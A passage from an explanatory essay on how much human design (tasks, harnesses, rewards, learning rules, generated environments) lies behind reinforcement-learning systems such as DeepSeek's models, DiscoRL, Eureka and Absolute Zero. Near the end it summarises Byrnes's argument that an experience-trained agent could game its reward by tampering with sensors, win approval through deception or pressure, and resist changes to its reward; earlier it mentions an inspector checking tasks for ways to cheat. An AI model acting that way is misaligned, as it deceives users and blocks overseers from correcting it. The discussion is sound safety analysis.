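For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek automated even more of the work. One agent designs a coding task, another builds it, several try to solve it, and an inspector looks for mistakes and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes tasks that fail inspection. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks. But people still supply much of the raw material. Employees and partner organisations use the model in their daily work, and DeepSeek turns their recorded sessions and complaints into new tasks. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a similar mix of automation and human input for the semiconductor industry, with environments generated from work scenarios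 that experts had reviewed.

### Is this hand-engineering under another name?

There is a fairly strong case that reasoning models owe much of their success to the problems, checkers and environments people build. DeepSeek writes that V4.1-Flash used no new training algorithms after pretraining, and that better data and environments account for "essentially all of the observed gains". DeepSeek also looks for weaknesses and builds tasks to correct them, similar to how OpenAI's engineers added a penalty when their Dota 2 heroes crowded into one lane.

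An experiment with V3.2 supports this view. DeepSeek took a version of the model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general machine-made tasks. It improved substantially on three tests of using unfamiliar tools. Training only on search and coding tasks didn't improve performance on those tests. The model evidently didn't learn to use tools in general from just any practice problems, so DeepSeek's choice of which tasks to build mattered.

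However, the people who build these tasks don't program the model to solve them. The trip-planning checker can test whether an itinerary meets the conditions, but it has no method for finding one. The developer's fix for the shop's software exists, but the model can't copy it. Most of these verifiers also check only the outcome, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 bonuses rewarded intermediate steps such as collecting gold.

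The same V3.2 experiment also supports this side, because the tests used environments and tools that the model had not met in training. By the rough test of generality, one trip-planning task is nearly useless elsewhere, but a large and varied collection seems to teach something that transfers. How much credit the designers deserve depends on how far it transfers. A model that trains on a copy of a spreadsheet program and then does well on spreadsheets has mostly learned what its designers chose. If it also does well on software that nobody copied for training, more of the credit belongs to reward and practice.

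Task building seems closest to designing an environment and a curriculum. It determines what the model learns to do much more than how the model does it. People still play a large role, because the range of tasks they build limits what the reward can teach.

### One model, two harnesses

People also write the software, often called a harness, that passes information to a trained model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. A test from September 2026 shows how much a harness can matter.

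ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses. The standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

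| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. These scores came from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. The maximum-effort runs cost $17,332 in the adapter and $26,098 in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

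OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid measures of different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker intended it to have. These features are general aids that contain no knowledge of the games. Both scores come from the same trained model, so the difference between them reflects support at test time, not how much people contributed during training.

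## Attempts to hand the designer's work to machines

People chose the learning rules, rewards and tasks behind the systems described so far. If machines can take over those choices, human design may turn out to have been needed only temporarily, as human game records were in Go. Researchers have now at least partly automated each kind of choice. In every case, though, they still had to specify something themselves, and what they specified matters as much as how well the system performed.

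### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Researchers spent years working out formulas like the one DQN uses to learn from its rewards. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, learns this kind of formula itself.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a neural network, the meta-network. The agent produces action probabilities, as usual, and also a list of extra predictions that have no preset meaning. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets towards which the agent adjusts its outputs. Its weights are random at first, so the targets are useless. They improve through a loop:

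1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own game. All of them update themselves with the same meta-network.
2. The program estimates how much reward the updated agents collect.
3. It works backwards through the agents' updates to find the change in the meta-network that would have led to more reward, and makes a small change in that direction.

In simplified form, an agent with weights $\theta$ updates itself by

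$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta)$$

where $L_\eta$ is the loss that a meta-network with weights $\eta$ defines, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The outer loop then changes $\eta$ in the direction $\nabla_\eta J(\theta')$, where $J(\theta')$ is the reward the updated agent earns. When this process ends, the researchers freeze $\eta$ and use the rule to train new agents from scratch.

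Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using the standard set of 57 Atari games. They tested it on two collections they had not used to discover it, ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (tasks in 3D worlds). They then added those collections to the training games to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL outperformed many existing algorithms, worked in games with very different observations and actions, and improved as they added more games. Some of the agent's extra predictions anticipated large rewards, although the researchers had not programmed it to predict them.

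The rule works on games it was not trained on, which passes the rough test of generality, so a machine has taken over some work that people used to do. But people chose the 57 games, and the games' designers had already written the scoring. People also decided what the meta-network could read and change, and designed the outer loop that improves it.

The choice of games may matter less than it seems. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier version of the idea, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) learned a rule only on toy environments, and it still achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) removed human-designed games from training. His 16 training games consist of neural networks with random weights, which take a state of 32 numbers and one of four actions and produce a new state and a reward. Half of the reward depends on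 whether the agent picked the action that a random strategy would pick, and half on a random score for the new state.

Gaspard then trained new agents on six games that people had designed. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Game | Untrained rule | Rule learned on random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
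| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The rule learned something from the random games, since it beat the untrained rule in all six tests, but it lost to DQN in every one. Gaspard did only one discovery run, with about 225 million steps of experience. By his account, Disco57 took roughly 34 billion, or 150 times as many, so it is unclear whether random games are poor training material or the training was too short. The games also weren't entirely random, because Gaspard kept only those in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple patterns of actions, and he selected half of the final set for having the largest gains.

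Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games. That is a poor result for a rule that had trained on all four Atari games in the table, but the test conditions were very different from those in its training. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen and learned from 4 million decisions per game, while DeepMind's agents learned from images over 200 million steps.

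### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system from NVIDIA and several universities, uses GPT-4, rather than a human designer, to write reward functions for robots by trial and error.

1. GPT-4 receives a one-line description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
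2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A separate measure of success, such as how fast the robot ran or whether it opened the door, scores each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Each run repeats this for five rounds, and the team did five runs per task. This let GPT-4 try up to 400 rewards per task, far more than a person would have the patience to try. Removing the record of the separate terms lowered the average score by 28.6%, so the model's changes evidently depended on it.

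The team tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the results section, it matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to include ties.

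It is hard to say whether the contest was fair. The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to work well with them. But Eureka chose among its candidates using the same success measure that decided the contest, and the comparison included only one human reward per task. In another test, Eureka started from the human reward and improved on it, even when that reward was poor. Ma, Liang and colleagues suspect that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a reward, which fits what Booth and colleagues found.

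Eureka also helped a simulated five-fingered hand learn to spin a pen, which nobody had managed before. The researchers designed a curriculum in which the hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the sequence of orientations that make up a spin. With Eureka's rewards but without this curriculum, the hand didn't complete a single spin.

Later systems search more efficiently. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining good rewards. On a scale where training directly on the success measure scores 0 and the human reward scores 1, R²E averaged 2.49 over six tasks and Eureka averaged 1.46. Much of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward scored only 0.12 and R²E scored a perfect 1.00, which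 counts as 8.1 on the normalised scale. Without that task, the averages would be 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka, so both would still beat the human rewards, but by much less.

### When nobody supplies the success measure

Eureka and R²E both need a person to write the success measure. This can be easy, as with the speed of a running robot, but for other goals it may be about as hard as writing the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They asked for a driver that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They replaced the success measure with a model that can interpret video, which compared the trained drivers in pairs and picked the best. One of the researchers then watched that driver and wrote comments for the next round.

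The team compared its results with those of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing program, which used a reward that experts had refined over a long period. The team counted a driver as acceptable if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

| Set-up (four rounds each) | Runs with an acceptable driver | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
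| Five rewards trained per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward trained per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five rewards trained per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few sentences from one person improved reliability more than training five times as many rewards. The video model judged fairly well, agreeing with experienced players 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the players themselves. The problem seems to have been in the comments, because without a person the rewards increasingly favoured drivers that bumped into other cars or left the track. People had also named and annotated the variables available to the language model.

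Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also removed the human comments. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a person still states the goal, but in words instead of numbers. A language model derives its own success measures from this goal and a description of the robot. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but only for the best candidates of several runs, because the average candidate failed.

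All these systems also depend on a pretrained language model. The benchmark tasks came out around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so its training data probably didn't include the rewards people had written for them. But the data presumably included a great deal about physics, robots and reward functions. Some of the expertise that robotics engineers used to put into a reward by hand now enters it through pretraining.

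### Worlds that generate their own tasks

Even when a language model rewrites the reward, the learner still faces a task that people built. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's attempt to produce tasks in bulk. XLand is a simulated 3D environment whose software generates the terrain, the objects and the goals, such as holding a yellow pyramid or staying out of an opponent's sight. Training used about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. A filter selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point in training, and an automatic procedure adjusted the filter's thresholds.

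The final agents earned some reward on nearly all the test tasks, apart from a few that are impossible even for people. They also made some progress on games, such as hide and seek, that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of training.

The follow-up, AdA (for adaptive agent), appeared in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). DeepMind added hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch, which raised the number of possible tasks to about $10^{40}$. AdA had a memory and several attempts at each task, so it could experiment at first and then use what it had found. It worked out new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people did. Like OpenAI's robot hand, it learned to adapt without being rewarded specifically for adapting.

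AdA learned better when the program selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability than when it drew them at random. But people had designed the space of possible tasks, including the shapes and colours, the kinds of relation a goal could involve, and the ways objects could react. An agent can't learn bargaining or long division in XLand however many tasks it plays, because no combination of these parts requires them.

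### A model that sets its own problems

Computer programs offer a much wider space of tasks than coloured objects do. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a language model invents programming problems and then trains on solving them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use three types of problem. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, with the list [1, 2, 3] as an example. Python runs the program and returns 12. That gives the following problems:

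- Deduction: given the program and the list, predict the output, 12.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 12, find a list that produces it. The list [6] would also be correct.
- Induction: given several lists with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

Python also checks the answers, so no person has to supply either problems or solutions. The same model earns 1 for solving a problem correctly. For proposing one, it earns

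$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts in which the model solves it. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. Problems that it always or never solves earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult problems earn the most, but the formula actually pays best for the hardest problems that the model can still occasionally solve.

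Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a Qwen model specialised in programming, and its average on nine standard tests of programming and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size trained by reinforcement learning averaged 48.6, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and used 57,000 human-selected problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary version on problems it invented, it averaged 46.8, so the human-selected problems still gave slightly better results from the same starting point. It is remarkable that the self-trained model came so close, and its mathematics score rose by 10.9 points without practice on any mathematics tests.

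An ablation on the ordinary version suggests that the human part of the design mattered more than the learned part:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3 |
| Proposer not shown its earlier problems | 43.8 |
| Model not trained to propose problems, only to solve them | 45.4 |
| Complete system | 46.8 |

Learning to propose better problems added 1.4 points. Having three types of problem instead of one, which was the researchers' idea, added 3.5.

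Zhao and colleagues call this learning with zero data, which is accurate only for the reinforcement learning stage. The models had already learned to program from human code, and their gains depended heavily on the model. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-selected problems. As with other experiments on Qwen, some of the improvement may come from bringing out habits the model learned in pretraining.

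The researchers also limited the system to programs that always give the same output for a given input, because those are easy to check. The restriction is sensible, but it confines the model's curriculum to tasks that a Python interpreter can check.

### Does design disappear or move up a level?

Richard Sutton would probably consider these projects a normal development. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods that use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding into their programs. This helped for a while and satisfied them personally, but programs that relied on larger-scale search or learning then did better. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods for making discoveries, and leave out what people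 have already discovered.

Go fits this account very well. DeepMind removed the human games, then the symmetries, then the simulator used in the search, and playing strength stayed the same or increased. Eureka fits too, since trying hundreds of reward functions mostly takes computing power.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson", that human ingenuity hadn't gone away. For example, people had designed the convolutional networks that took over computer vision, and had built assumptions into them. On this view, each time a machine takes over one level of design, people work on the level above. The results above support him to some extent. People no longer wrote DiscoRL's update rule or Eureka's rewards, but they wrote the procedure that found the rule, picked the games, and wrote Eureka's success measures.

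Moving human design up a level can still save a lot of work. A walking reward is useful for one kind of robot, while one learning rule can serve many games, so people contribute less to each result. Sutton's essay also leaves room for human design, because the methods of discovery he tells researchers to build in have to be built by somebody. The two sides disagree mainly about how much specific knowledge the remaining design has to contain. DiscoRL needed very little knowledge of any particular test game, while Eureka needed a new success measure for every task.

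Defenders of learning also argue that evolution produced the brain's built-in structure by trial and error, so innate knowledge is itself a result of learning, over a longer time. Gary Marcus replies that the structure is still built in, however it arose. He separates what evolution gives an individual at the start from what that individual then learns from experience, and only the latter is learning in the sense that he and his opponents were debating.

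He is right that the distinction matters for explaining a particular system. An agent trained with DiscoRL starts with a good learning rule, and its success depends partly on that rule, whether a person or a machine found it. But the defenders have a point that people may not need to supply the starting equipment in the future if an outer loop can find it. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. DiscoRL's outer loop used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours to search for one component inside a framework that people had designed. A search for everything that evolution found would be far larger, and it would still need a world to run in and some standard for what survives.

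### Who chooses the reward?

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Sutton propose going further. They argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data, and that future agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. They want rewards to be based on an action's measured consequences rather than on people's judgement of the action before its consequences are known. Their examples include exam results, profits, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

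In *Reward is enough*, David Silver and Richard Sutton had argued that almost any reward could produce intelligence. But an agent meant to help someone needs a reward connected to what that person wants, so their later paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposes a system with two levels. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines relevant measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked, into a single reward. The agent learns from that reward all day, and the user's occasional feedback adjusts how the network combines the measurements. If the agent starts to do harm, signs of human concern should lead to a change in the reward before the harm becomes serious.

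Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, replied in "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem" (2025). He argues that the proposal doesn't answer the hardest question, which is what reward would make a very capable agent actually care about people. Measurements are easy to game, since an agent can raise a fitness score by tampering with the device that reports it. If the reward also depends on the user's feedback, the agent can win approval through deception or pressure. An agent that foresees a change to its reward also has a reason to prevent the change. Byrnes thinks people are kind to each other partly because evolution gave the human brain social drives, and nobody knows how to write down an equivalent for a machine.

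The reward-writing experiments give Silver and Sutton some support. In Gran Turismo, one person's comments after each round were enough to produce an acceptable driver every time. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a similar result when a person told Eureka in words how a simulated humanoid should run. The robot ran somewhat more slowly than one trained for speed, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it. These successes don't answer Byrnes's objection, however, because it concerns agents that can recognize they are being judged and act on that, which a racing program can't do. DeepSeek's trouble with preference rewards was a mild form of the problem Byrnes describes, in a language model.

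Even if the two-level system works as intended, people would still choose the goal and judge the results. Silver and Sutton intend this, since their proposal is meant to reduce how much people have to specify while leaving the final say to the user.

### Two companies with no results yet

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue this programme. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, according to Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience. It would learn without pretraining or human examples to imitate, in a world built to teach it. Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, is also a cofounder, according to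 Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026).

A superlearner of this kind would be the most direct test so far of how much reward can do without human data. It would also depend heavily on the design of its world, as XLand did. Ineffable has published nothing that bears on either question. FutureSearch's forecast *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* found no papers and only an introductory note on the company's website. A FutureSearch timeline records that the training cluster came online in June 2026 but lists no demonstration or benchmark result after that. The company has raised $1.1 billion, which reflects investors' hopes rather than evidence that the method works.

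Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed, who had led the work on the joystick-playing robot at Keen Technologies. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab wants agents to learn from experience rather than from large data sets. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* adds that the lab wants them to learn continuously and run on about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

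Oak Lab has so far announced aims but no results, though Sutton had already outlined a design called OaK in a 2025 talk. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains that every part of the agent would keep learning, and each weight would have its own learning rate, also learned. The agent would keep creating new abstractions. It would invent features to describe its situation, set itself subproblems based on the most useful features, learn to solve them and use the solutions in planning. None of this is specific to a game or a robot, so the design closely follows the advice in "The Bitter Lesson".

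Sutton himself says that important steps are missing. A listener, galtay, recorded Sutton's estimate of progress on each step in notes on the talk. According to these notes, learning to maximise reward would be finished if anyone knew how to do deep learning continually, and there were "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal" for generating new features. Inventing features is much of what human designers do now, for instance when they decide what a network should receive as input.

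Sutton's earlier research offers some evidence on continual learning. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, he and colleagues at the University of Alberta found that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, and that continual backpropagation, a method that resets a few little-used units at a time, preserves it. In Sequoia's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says the method's ideas could also stop networks from forgetting old tasks, a stronger claim than the paper's.

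In the same podcast, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must correct its approximations for as long as it runs. If they are right, a world that people build will always leave out things an agent needs to learn, which is a problem for Ineffable's plan. Learning in the real world avoids that limit, but it is slow. At 20 actions per second, a single robot would need nearly two months, not counting repairs, to complete the 100 million steps DreamerV3 took to find diamonds.
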